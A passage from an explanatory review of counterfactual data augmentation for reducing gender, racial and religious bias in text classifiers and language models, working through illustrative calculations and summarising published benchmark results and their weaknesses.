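A developer can therefore add a pronoun without new texts, but has to know which pronoun to add and repeat the training when another comes into use.

### Templates for abuse

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) added gender-neutral forms to the usual template test for abusive language and applied it to classifiers trained on several hate-speech collections. The bias on the neutral sentences was closer to the bias on sentences about men than on those about women.

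This fits what is known about the 2018 tweets, where female words were common in the sexist examples. The result is only partly reassuring, because neutral forms mostly refer to people whose gender is unstated. A classifier might handle those forms well and still wrongly flag a sentence that says someone is non-binary. The experiment measured bias without trying to reduce it, so it needed new templates but no new training data.

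Extending Park and colleagues' augmentation to neutral wording would have a side effect. In the invented collection of 1,000 tweets, 250 mention a woman or a man, and 125 of these are sexist. Suppose the developer adds a swapped copy and a neutral copy of each.

| Tweets without gendered words (illustration) | Sexist / all | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 / 750 | 10% |
| Neutral copies | 125 / 250 | 50% |
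| Together | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

Words such as "they" and "person" now become signs of sexism, which they were not before. Many of the copied labels would also be wrong. For example, "Women are bad leaders" becomes "People are bad leaders", which is not sexist but would keep the sexist label.

### Language models since 2025

In 2023, a test called MISGENDERED gave language models a person's pronouns and a sentence with a gap, and measured how often they filled the gap with the right form. The models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with five newer models, using the versions available in July 2025.

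| Model, without examples in the prompt | "He" | "She" | "They" | Eight neopronouns, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3–98.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9–100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9–85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2–70.0% |

The two strongest models had largely solved this task, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. DeepSeek-V3's low scores are probably weak evidence of how it handles neopronouns, since it also got "he" wrong four times in five. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it reached 99.7% for "they" and at least 72.6% for every neopronoun. Examples also raised Qwen2.5's scores on neopronouns to between 89.2% and 97.9%. Adding examples to the prompt is useful for developers who can't retrain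 a model on swapped data.

Models can fill in a missing pronoun more easily than they can use the right one when writing freely. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue texts that used one of eleven sets of pronouns. The best model, Claude 4, kept to the given set 75% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 73% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from models avoiding pronouns rather than using the wrong ones, since almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations contained no pronoun.

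When the prompt said only something like "My friend is a doctor", no model used a neopronoun, and "they" rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns for occupations. Shan and colleagues count this against the models, because their score for such prompts is highest when all the pronoun sets they compare are equally common. That standard is questionable because few people use "xe", so a model that used it as often as "he" would be describing a very unusual population. The low share of "they" is harder to defend, because "they" suits any friend whose gender the prompt doesn't state.

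On mathematical word problems, the pronoun hardly mattered. The best models solved about 92% of them, with little variation across the eleven sets. The score that Shan and colleagues use here is

1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ is the average accuracy over the pronoun sets and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the accuracy varies between them. As an illustration, a model with an accuracy of 90% for "he" and "she" and 20% for the nine other sets would score 0.55, but a version of the test limited to "he" and "she" would give it a perfect 1. Like FPED, the score can also look perfect for a useless model.

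### Small biases and an exception

In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) tested seven masked language models, an older type that learns by filling in hidden words. They measured how strongly each model associates positive traits such as empathy with male words, female words and five neopronouns. In most of the models, they found small or no bias against neopronouns.

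"Small" here refers to how much of the variation in the scores gender explains, not to the size of the gap. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, the gap for empathy was 0.19 between male and female words and 1.55 between male words and neopronouns. The gap still counted as small because gender explained less than 3% of the variation. The models' training data ends in 2019.

ALBERT was the exception. Both its versions were unbiased between men and women, but the smaller one had the strongest bias against neopronouns of all seven models. In a separate trial with Llama 3.1-8B, a newer text-generating model, Shrestha and colleagues found no significant bias between men and women, but a medium to large bias against neopronouns for every trait. The smaller ALBERT and Llama would both have appeared unbiased in a test that compared only men and women.

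### Pronouns and the people who use them

Tang and colleagues also reversed their task and asked models to infer a person's gender from a sentence with a name and a pronoun. When a typically female name was paired with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer, "male", only 41.7% of the time. With neopronouns, DeepSeek-V3 answered "non-binary" in 99.5% of cases when the name was typically female, but only 70.1% when it was typically male.

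The names evidently influenced the answers, which is a fault if it leads a model to override the pronouns someone has asked for. But the answer key relies on "he" meaning a man and a neopronoun meaning a non-binary person, which isn't always the case.

Jacobs and Grobol (2025), in *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*, propose dropping such rules. In their model, each person has a set of pronoun probabilities, which change as the speaker hears how others refer to that person. The model can therefore represent someone who uses both "she" and "they" or who changes pronouns, and it may need only one example to adjust. Jacobs and Grobol describe the mathematics but report no experiments. A swap program built on this idea would need a record of the people in each text instead of a list of male and female words.

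### Does swapped text leave out what matters?

A swapped text about a non-binary person is a text about a man or a woman with the pronouns changed. It doesn't describe choosing a new name, explaining one's pronouns to a colleague, or the hostility aimed specifically at non-binary people. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data and warn that better results on swapped texts may not carry over to what non-binary people write.

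Some evidence suggests that the missing contexts matter. In *Non-binary gender expression in online interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter users who state their pronouns and found that non-binary users send and receive tweets with higher toxicity scores than other groups. The scores for tweets they receive may well reflect real hostility, but the scores for tweets they send could partly be false alarms, for instance when people use a reclaimed slur for themselves or quote an insult. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that language models do make such errors on gender-queer writing.

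Some abuse consists of deliberately using the wrong pronoun for someone, as in the invented tweet "Alex can ask for 'they' all day, but he's a man." If a program changes the gendered words to neutral ones, the tweet becomes "Alex can ask for 'they' all day, but they're a person", which is harmless but still labeled "abusive". Swapping the genders in a text about a man or a woman would not produce the original tweet either, so swapped texts would give a classifier no examples of this kind of abuse.

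The usual reply is that some exposure is better than none, and the experiments support this for grammar. The Swedish tagger needed only 227 artificial sentences, and the Dutch system improved after a few documents. A pronoun has the same grammatical function whatever the text is about, so a model can learn that function from sentences about men and women.

For abuse detection, the reply is much weaker. Swapped texts might keep a classifier from treating "xe" as a strange word, but it can't learn from them which remarks about non-binary people are hostile, and the swapped texts' labels may be wrong. It would help more to add human-labelled examples of real abuse, along with harmless texts by and about non-binary people, like the Wikipedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added for other identity terms.

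Even for grammar, there are few results on real texts. Lund and colleagues cite an English coreference test built from texts about non-binary people, in which 35% of the pronouns are singular "they". The best system had an F1 score of 34 out of 100 on this test, compared with 60 on an ordinary one. That system is from 2021 or earlier, and the texts may be harder for other reasons. Van Boven and colleagues suggest building a similar collection for Dutch, which would let researchers check whether a system trained on swapped documents also does better on real ones.

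## Race, religion and other attributes with many categories

Park and colleagues expected their methods to extend easily to "other identity problems like racial" bias. Gender swapping, as they used it, needs only two groups and a list of word pairs. Race and religion have more groups, people disagree about what the groups are, and the words for them often have other meanings.

### One copy is no longer enough

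Adding one swapped copy of each text gives two groups the same share of toxic texts, but it doesn't do so for three. Suppose a collection has 100 texts about each of the groups A, B and C, and that 60, 20 and 10 of them are toxic. The program adds one copy of each text with the group changed to the next one, so A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. Group A then has its own 60 toxic texts and 10 copied from C, or 70 out of 200. Group B has its own 20 and 60 copied from A, or 80 out of 200, which is now the highest rate.

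| Group (illustration) | Before | One copy, about the next group | One copy, about a random other group | Copies about both other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 37.5% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 27.5% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% |

Picking the other group at random is better, but on average it still leaves a quarter of every gap. For *k* groups of equal size, where *rᵢ* is the toxic rate of group *i* and *R* is the sum of all the rates, one random copy per text gives group *i* a new rate of

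½ [*rᵢ* + (*R* − *rᵢ*) / (*k* − 1)],

so the share of each gap that remains is (*k* − 2) / (2(*k* − 1)). This is zero for two groups and a quarter for three, and it approaches a half as the number of groups grows. With 35 groups, as many as the identity terms that Garg and colleagues used in training, it is 49%.

Removing the gaps completely takes *k* − 1 copies of every text. CDS can be extended to keep the collection the same size by replacing each group with one drawn at random from all *k*. In the illustration, this gives every group 30% on average. The draw has to include the original group. If the program always picks a different one, A ends up at 15%, B at 35% and C at 40%, so A goes from having the most toxic texts to having the fewest.

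Some recent work still swaps in pairs. *Multiple-Debias* (2026), which describes a method for multilingual models, pairs "Jewish" with "Christian" and "African" with "European". In the illustration, swapping only A and C would bring both to 35% and leave B at 20%.

The number of possible versions also multiplies when a sentence mentions several attributes. With three genders, five races and six religions, a sentence that mentions all three attributes of one person has 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 versions, and a sentence about two such people has 8,100. Random replacement avoids this growth but leaves few examples of each combination. If a word occurs in 90 such sentences, each combination appears with it once on average, but any particular combination has a 37% chance of never appearing with it.

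### Which categories, and which words

A developer first has to choose which groups to swap between. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) use six racial and ethnic categories from the US census. They acknowledge that the census classes people of Arab descent as white, which many people dispute. A program that follows the census can't replace "white" with "Arab", although Arabs are often targets of abuse. "Jewish" can refer to a religion or an ethnicity, and swapping it for "Christian" only makes sense when it refers to the religion.

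"Black" and "white", the most common English words for race, are also colours. Qian and colleagues give the example "the white pawn attacked the black bishop", where a word-list swap would switch the colours of the chess pieces. A swap could also turn a white shirt into an "Asian shirt". Developers therefore often leave "black" and "white" off their lists, but then the program misses many of the sentences that matter most.

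Texts often indicate race without naming it. A first name may suggest a race, but people of many backgrounds share most names. When Qian and colleagues asked workers to rewrite text so that a man called Malcolm was African American, some changed the name, while others kept it because Malcolm could already be Black. Places are no more reliable as signs of race. Changing "Australian" to "Black" treats the two as alternatives, although many people are both. Dialect is even harder to change because it affects the whole text. If a classifier has learned to associate African American English with abuse, swapping the terms for racial groups does not remove that association.

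Each religion has its own vocabulary, so changing one word isn't enough. Garg and colleagues point out that the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple". A word list can include places of worship and holy books, but it will always have gaps. For example, a program whose list pairs "priest" with "imam" but lacks "Mass" and "Easter" would turn "The priest said Mass on Easter Sunday" into "The imam said Mass on Easter Sunday".

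### Three races and three religions

Meade and colleagues tried the swap on race and religion as well as gender. They further trained four older language models (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on a tenth of English Wikipedia plus swapped copies, with a separate run for each attribute. They used the usual word pairs for gender and sets of three words for race and religion.

| Attribute | Words that replace one another |
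|---|---|
| Race | Three sets of words for groups, such as "black", "white" and "asian"; three sets of places, such as "africa", "america" and "china" |
| Religion | Six sets covering Judaism, Christianity and Islam, with words for the faith, its followers, holy book, clergy and place of worship, such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque" |

Half of the sets for race consist of places, so a sentence about elections in America can become one about elections in Africa. "Africa" also appears with different words in different sets. The sets for religion are tidier, but they leave out Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. Meade and colleagues don't explain whether they make one copy of a sentence or two, which matters a great deal with three groups.

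They used three tests. SEAT measures how closely a model's representations link a group with certain words, such as pleasant or unpleasant ones, and an effect size of 0 means no difference. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped wording to its opposite, and 50% is neutral. The table shows the scores before and after training on the swapped texts.

| Attribute and model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
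|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 0.62 → 0.72 | 60.3% → 59.6% | 57.3% → 56.1% |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 62.7% → 64.0% | 56.9% → 56.9% |
| Race, BERT | 0.62 → 0.57 | 57.0% → 56.7% | 62.3% → 56.7% |
| Race, GPT-2 | 0.45 → 0.14 | 58.9% → 57.3% | 59.7% → 60.7% |
| Religion, BERT | 0.49 → 0.34 | 59.7% → 58.4% | 62.9% → 60.0% |
| Religion, GPT-2 | 0.38 → 0.14 | 63.3% → 63.6% | 62.9% → 51.4% |

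Meade and colleagues conclude that the five debiasing techniques they tested, taken together, work less consistently for race and religion than for gender. The swap alone didn't follow this pattern. Across the four models and three tests, it moved nine of the twelve scores closer to neutral for race, nine for religion and seven for gender.

This is weak support for Park and colleagues' claim, because many of the changes are tiny or have another explanation. CrowS-Pairs contains only 105 pairs of sentences about religion, so BERT improved on just three pairs and GPT-2 on twelve. ALBERT improved on all six tests for race and religion, but it also became a much worse language model. It preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one in 89.8% of cases before the swaps, 79.1% after the race swap and 75.9% after the religion swap. This decline could explain its better bias scores on StereoSet,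 where a model that chose at random would score a perfect 50%. Without ALBERT, scores improved on six of nine tests for race, six for religion and five for gender.

An average can also hide what happens to particular groups. BERT's SEAT score for religion combines four tests, two comparing Christian with Muslim terms and two comparing Christian with Jewish terms. The swap reduced the bias in favour of Christian over Muslim terms from 0.74 to 0.36 in one test and from 1.01 to 0.42 in the other. But in one of the Christian–Jewish tests, the score moved from −0.15 to −0.47, away from neutral and in favour of the Jewish terms. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a side effect of this kind can't occur with only two groups. None of the tests compared Jewish with Muslim terms.

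Self-Debias, another of the five techniques, needs no word sets. It gives the model a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their religion" and makes the words that become more likely under that prompt less likely in the real output. It lowered BERT's StereoSet score to 54.3% for race and 57.3% for religion, slightly better than the swap did. But it relies on what the model has already learned to associate with discrimination, and it only works on generated text, so it can't debias a classifier that detects abusive tweets.

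### Nearly 100,000 rewrites by hand

Qian and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI research laboratory, used human judgement instead of a word list. Over five months, 524 workers on Mechanical Turk rewrote 98,583 passages from books, film reviews, Wikipedia and other sources. One worker marked the words that revealed someone's gender, race or age, another assigned each word to a category, and a third rewrote the passage so that one person belonged to a different category.

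| Attribute | Categories | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | man; woman; non-binary or unspecified | 70% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian; Black; Latino or Hispanic; Native American (including Alaska Natives); Pacific Islander (including Hawaiians); white | 14.7% |
| Age | child; young (18–44); middle-aged (45–64); senior (65 and over); adult of unspecified age | 14.6% |

When several workers received the same passage and the same instruction, about 95% of their words matched. But when four experts audited 300 rewrites, they found that 26% were incomplete or incorrect, for example because the worker had missed a later pronoun, and that 45% changed a fact. Queen Victoria became King Victor, and Scottish soldiers at Bannockburn became Black. Some rewrites were harmful. "White trash" became "black trash", a new slur, and "white supremacy" became "cherokee supremacy", which casts an oppressed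 people as oppressors. Qian and colleagues removed 43 such examples but expect that others remain.

They used the rewrites to train the perturber, a version of the language model BART with 406 million parameters. It takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target category, and rewrites every reference to that person to match the category. For "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", a word-list program wrote "kiss him friends cheek" and also made the friend male. The perturber wrote "his friends cheek" and left the friend female. On held-out passages, it scored 86.7 out of 100 for similarity to the human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two word-list programs. It had an advantage because it was trained on rewrites by the same workers.

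#### Training on the rewritten text

Qian and colleagues then used the perturber to rewrite 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained a language model, FairBERTa, from scratch on the result. For comparison, they trained an identical model, RoBERTa, on the original text. Each arrow in the table runs from RoBERTa to FairBERTa. HolisticBias is the share of pairs of descriptions, such as two ethnic groups, that the model treats significantly differently in template sentences.

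| Test | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.26 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Association tests with significant bias | 6 → 4 of 16 | 9 → 5 of 14 | 2 → 2 of 2 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50% is neutral) | 54.6% → 51.1% | 54.8% → 54.3% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

The rewriting helped with gender and race on all three tests but not with age, where one score became clearly worse. Qian and colleagues suspect this is because age can be expressed in so many ways. "I was born 25 years ago", for example, contains no word that would be on a list of age terms. FairBERTa was no less accurate than RoBERTa, averaging 83.6 points on six ordinary language tasks compared with RoBERTa's 83.0.

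Even for race, most of the difference measured by HolisticBias remained. One possible reason is that the program replaces passages instead of adding copies, and its published procedure always picks a different category from the original. In the illustration with three groups, that rule reversed the bias. The effect should be much weaker here, because the program changes only one person in each passage of up to 256 words or word parts.

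Developers who can't afford to train a language model from scratch can rewrite only the fine-tuning texts. Qian and colleagues also tested this, counting how many of a classifier's answers changed when the perturber altered the demographic details of people in the test texts. The table shows the unweighted average over five tasks, calculated from their published figures.

| Text for pre-training | Fine-tuned on original texts | Fine-tuned on rewritten texts |
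|---|---|---|
| Original (RoBERTa) | 5.7% of answers changed | 3.3% |
| Rewritten (FairBERTa) | 4.7% | 3.3% |

On average, rewriting only the fine-tuning texts worked as well as rewriting both the pretraining and fine-tuning texts, although three of the five tasks had their lowest figure when both were rewritten. This is good news for developers with small budgets. But the perturber also produced the test texts, and most of its changes were to gender. In one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it changed gender in 32.9% of the examples and race in 0.8%, so the table provides little evidence about race.

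An expert also checked the original labels on 125 rewritten examples and judged 116 still correct. But none of the tasks was abuse detection, where Qian and colleagues warn that copied labels can be wrong.

### Do separate balances add up?

The perturber changes one attribute of one person at a time. Qian and colleagues chose this limit because changing several at once would make the dataset much larger. Their categories allow 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 combinations. Balancing gender and then race may not be enough to protect Black women, for example, even if it protects women and Black people in general.

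Equal rates for each attribute do not guarantee equal rates for combinations of attributes. Suppose 50% of texts about Black women and 50% of texts about white men are toxic, compared with 10% for Black men and 10% for white women. If each of these four groups has the same number of texts, the rate is 30% for women, men, Black people and white people. A developer who checks one attribute at a time would miss the difference of 40 percentage points between the combinations.

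Swapping can balance the combinations of race and gender, but only if the developer applies the second swap to the copies from the first. This matters, for example, when a dataset has 100 texts about each combination but a higher rate of toxic texts only for Black women.

| Texts about (illustration) | Before | Gender copies and race copies, made separately | Race swap applied to originals and gender copies |
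|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| Black men | 20% | 33% | 30% |
| white women | 20% | 33% | 30% |
| white men | 20% | 20% | 30% |

In the middle column, no text about a Black woman has a counterpart about a white man, because that would require changing both attributes. White men therefore keep their low rate. Applying one swap after the other adds the missing version, but the dataset then has four texts for every original.

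Even this only works for texts that mention both attributes. "The woman was late" doesn't indicate the woman's race, so a race swap leaves it unchanged. Qian and colleagues found that texts commonly used to train language models seldom state all of a person's characteristics. The alternative is to insert them, as *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) does in a test for language models, turning "the female employee" into "the young female employee" and "the older female employee". A quality check removes "the child female employee". Inserted words can still sound odd, because writers usually mention race or age only when it matters. For example, one of Qian and colleagues' workers changed "her parents" to "her young adult parents".

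In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) create extra training data for a small group from the larger groups it belongs to, instead of editing sentences. Data about Black women, for example, is generated from data about women and data about Black people. On four datasets of text and images, classifiers trained this way treated combined groups more fairly than those trained with methods that aim at ordinary group fairness. They were also less prone to "leveling down", or reaching equality by making results worse for the groups that had been better off.

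#### What happens in trained models

Balancing the data does not guarantee balanced errors, and the evidence on combinations of attributes is mixed. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) compared methods that treat each attribute separately with methods that treat attributes in combination. They changed the model instead of the data, for example by adding a penalty during training when the share of hateful tweets it caught differed between groups. They grouped the tweets by their writers' gender, age, race and whether they lived in the United States. Each attribute had two values, which gives 80 groups, counting those defined by one attribute and those defined by several.

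Without a remedy, the share of hateful tweets caught in a group differed from the overall share by 10 percentage points on average, and by 34 in the worst case. When Subramanian and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10%, penalising the attributes separately cut the average to 3 points but the worst case only to 27. Penalising all 80 groups cut the average to 5 points and the worst case to 15. The separate penalties look better on the average alone, although they left one group much further behind.

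The result did not hold for their other task, telling nurses from surgeons by their biographies. The attributes there were gender and the wealth of the person's country, and the separate penalties had both the lower average and the lower worst case. This simpler approach may have been enough because two attributes produce few combinations to overlook.

Studies on removing attributes from a model's representations also disagree. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reports that removing the sum or average of the gender and race directions increased word embeddings' bias against groups defined by both. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), removing each attribute separately also hid their combinations. The methods differ in how thoroughly they remove an attribute. A representation with no information about gender or race, alone or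 together, can't reveal their combination, but removing only an averaged direction leaves much of that information in place.

Current models still have this problem. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on questions likely to elicit stereotyped answers. The gaps between groups defined by more than one attribute were sometimes small, but the answers could still be unevenly distributed among those groups.

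Debiasing a model for one attribute can unintentionally affect another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study of machine-learning systems in which making a system fairer for one attribute made it less fair for another in 57.5% of scenarios on average. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), in contrast, reports that a method aimed only at gender and race also improved scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance. It suggests that the biases are probably connected inside the model. Damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because the scores come from CrowS-Pairs, where choosing at random gives a perfectly fair score of 50%. One small model's overall score fell past neutral, from 58.2% to 46.2%.

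## Swapped text in language models and what bias scores show

A language model learns from plain text without human labels. During training it predicts a hidden word or the next word, and the text supplies the right answer. Training on "The engineer said he was late" makes the model more likely to predict "he" after "engineer", while training on the swapped copy makes it more likely to predict "she".

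Language models train on unlabeled text, so a swapped copy can't end up with the wrong label. But the model learns to produce sentences like those in its training text, so clumsy wording in the swapped copies does more harm than it would in training a classifier.

Developers can use swapped text to pre-train a model from scratch, as Qian and colleagues did with rewritten text, or to train a finished model further, as Meade and colleagues did. Further training takes much less compute, but the model has already learned the associations in the original text.

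### How preferences between sentences become a score

Both methods need a test that works without labels. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers write sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (unrelated).

The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is neutral. The language modelling score, *lms*, is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, ideally 100. A third score combines the two:

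*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50.

A model with an *lms* of 80 and an *ss* of 60 gets an *icat* score of 80 × 40 / 50 = 64. A model that chooses at random gets 50 on all three scores. In a comparison by Parihar and colleagues, BERT treated with INLP had an almost neutral *ss* of 49.2, but its *lms* was 50.3, so it was barely better than chance at choosing a meaningful word such as "determined" over an unrelated one such as "fish".

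*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, 262 of them about gender. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words for the group. In one pair, one sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" instead of "female".

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would favour common words, such as "John" over "Shaniqua". Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the group words visible, hide each of the shared words *uᵢ* in turn, and add up how well the model predicts them:

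score(*S*) = Σ log P(*uᵢ* | all other words in *S*).

The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score, so it doesn't measure how strong the preferences are. A model that slightly prefers the stereotyped sentence in every pair gets 100, while one that strongly prefers it in half the pairs and strongly prefers the less stereotyped sentence in the rest gets 50. Nangia and colleagues therefore add that an unbiased model should also score the two sentences about equally.

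CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ in the group they mention, while StereoSet keeps the group fixed and changes what the sentence says about it. A model can therefore treat men and women identically and still miss the ideal score of 50 on StereoSet. For example, one item completes "My mother is very ..." with "overbearing" or "accomplished". If a model assigns "overbearing" a higher probability than "accomplished" for both mothers and fathers, the item still counts as a preference for the stereotype.

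### Pre-training on 100 million words

Pre-training even an older model like BERT takes more than 500 hours on a modern graphics processor, so few researchers repeat it to test a remedy for bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut this to about 30 hours by using a model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on little text. The challenge's 100-million-word training set is about as much language as a 13-year-old may have encountered, and male words are twice as common in it as female ones.

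The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which enlarged the training data by about 59%. They measured bias by averaging scores from CrowS-Pairs and the fill-in-the-gap part of StereoSet, and performance by averaging three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The swap slowed learning at first, but with longer training the model performed nearly as well as one trained on the original text, and its bias grew much less. Runs with four random seeds gave similar results.

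Across 16 standard language models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between performance and bias, so the model trained on swapped text could be less biased only because it was weaker. To check, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences in place of the swapped ones. It lost as much performance as the model trained on swapped text, but its bias fell only slightly. Gender balance therefore explains most of the improvement, rather than repetition or lower performance.

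The performance loss may come from differences in collection size. Trhlik and colleagues compared all models over the same 140,000 training steps, which cover the original text 20 times but a collection 59% larger only about 12.6 times.

They also rewrote the collection with the perturber, the model that Qian and colleagues had trained on human rewrites. It changed gender in 79% of the passages and race in 6%. This reduced bias more than the word-list swap did, and the model performed slightly better than the one trained on the original text. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text was more varied and that changing race as well as gender helped. But the perturber replaces passages instead of adding copies, so the model could still make about 20 passes over the text. Pre-training with CDS, which doesn't enlarge the collection either, would show how much of the difference comes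 from better rewriting.

### Expanding the swapped sentences

Parihar and colleagues call their method of rewriting and filtering swapped sentences Context-CDA. The larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrites the sentences. To decide which to discard, they sample several versions of each sentence, group the versions that mean the same, and measure how uncertain the smaller model is about which meaning is intended.

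They tested five models: BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the gender scores for the two that they tested most fully.

| Model and further training | StereoSet: *ss* (50 is neutral) | StereoSet: *lms* | StereoSet: *icat* | CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT, word-list swap | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
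| GPT-2, none | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, word-list swap | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

The word-list swap lowered BERT's combined score because the loss in language ability outweighed the small reduction in bias. Context-CDA avoided most of this loss in both BERT and GPT-2. It also moved both models' stereotype scores closer to the neutral score of 50, but more than three quarters of the original distance remained in BERT and nearly half in GPT-2.

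The differences on CrowS-Pairs are tiny. The test has 262 pairs about gender. BERT's improvement from the word-list swap to Context-CDA is four pairs, and GPT-2's three scores are all within four pairs of one another. Before any treatment, GPT-2 was nearly neutral on CrowS-Pairs but more biased than BERT on StereoSet.

Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for three practical tasks, including guessing occupations from biographies, and measured the gap between the genders. Context-CDA did better than the word-list swap in one of six comparisons and about as well in the other five.

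### Testing with the words used in training

Parihar and colleagues also had GPT-2 continue sentences from StereoSet and looked at how it ranked about 200 gendered words. The most common split in the top 20 was 7 male words and 13 female ones before treatment, and 8 and 12 after either kind of swap. The change is small, and the test is partly circular because the words came from the same published list as the pairs used for the training swap.

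Suppose a language model has perfectly learned a collection that contains every text *x* exactly as often as its swapped version *c*(*x*). Then

P(*x*) = P(*c*(*x*))

for every text. A test that compares *x* with *c*(*x*) will find no bias, whatever else the model has learned. The model may still favour men when a sentence contains "lad" or "lass", if those words were not on the list, and indirect bias between words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" may remain. Such a test therefore partly measures whether the model learned the swap, which is why Lu and colleagues expected their naive swap to do so well.

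CrowS-Pairs overlaps somewhat with swapped training data, because some of its pairs differ only in "female" and "male", exactly as a swap list would produce. StereoSet overlaps less, because its options differ in the attribute, not the gender. A developer can also leave some word pairs out of the training swap and test on those, as Garg and colleagues did with identity terms.

### Faults in the test sentences

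Many of the test sentences are also poor measures of stereotyping. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a StereoSet item meant to test for racial stereotypes. The item begins with someone who likes Norwegian salmon and then offers two sentences about an exchange student. A pair in CrowS-Pairs compares a Scottish horse with an American one.

Blodgett and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen items from each part of the tests. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items had none of the faults they looked for, compared with 6% and 0% in the two parts of StereoSet. These figures rise only to between 7% and 10% if basic faults such as spelling mistakes are ignored. This is a strict standard. In Nangia and colleagues' own check, crowdworkers had accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of those from StereoSet. But the *CrowS-Pairs* project page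 now carries a warning that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias.

Some comparisons are still useful despite the tests' faults. The BabyLM models were all scored on the same tests, and the swap lowered bias much more than random duplication did. But the faults are a good reason not to read much into a difference of four pairs or treat a score of 50 as proof that a model is fair.

### Does a better score lead to fairer decisions?

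StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are intrinsic measures, which test a model's associations outside any application. Application measures compare a model's errors or decisions for different groups on an actual task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of measure.

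Researchers still disagree about whether this holds for newer models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation for a male pronoun than for a female one, first from the probabilities of its continuations and then from its answers to a prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model.

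This correlation shows that the same occupations remained biased in the same direction, not how large the bias was. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%. Both measurements also used the same sentences, so the result is little evidence of whether a StereoSet score predicts behaviour on a different task.

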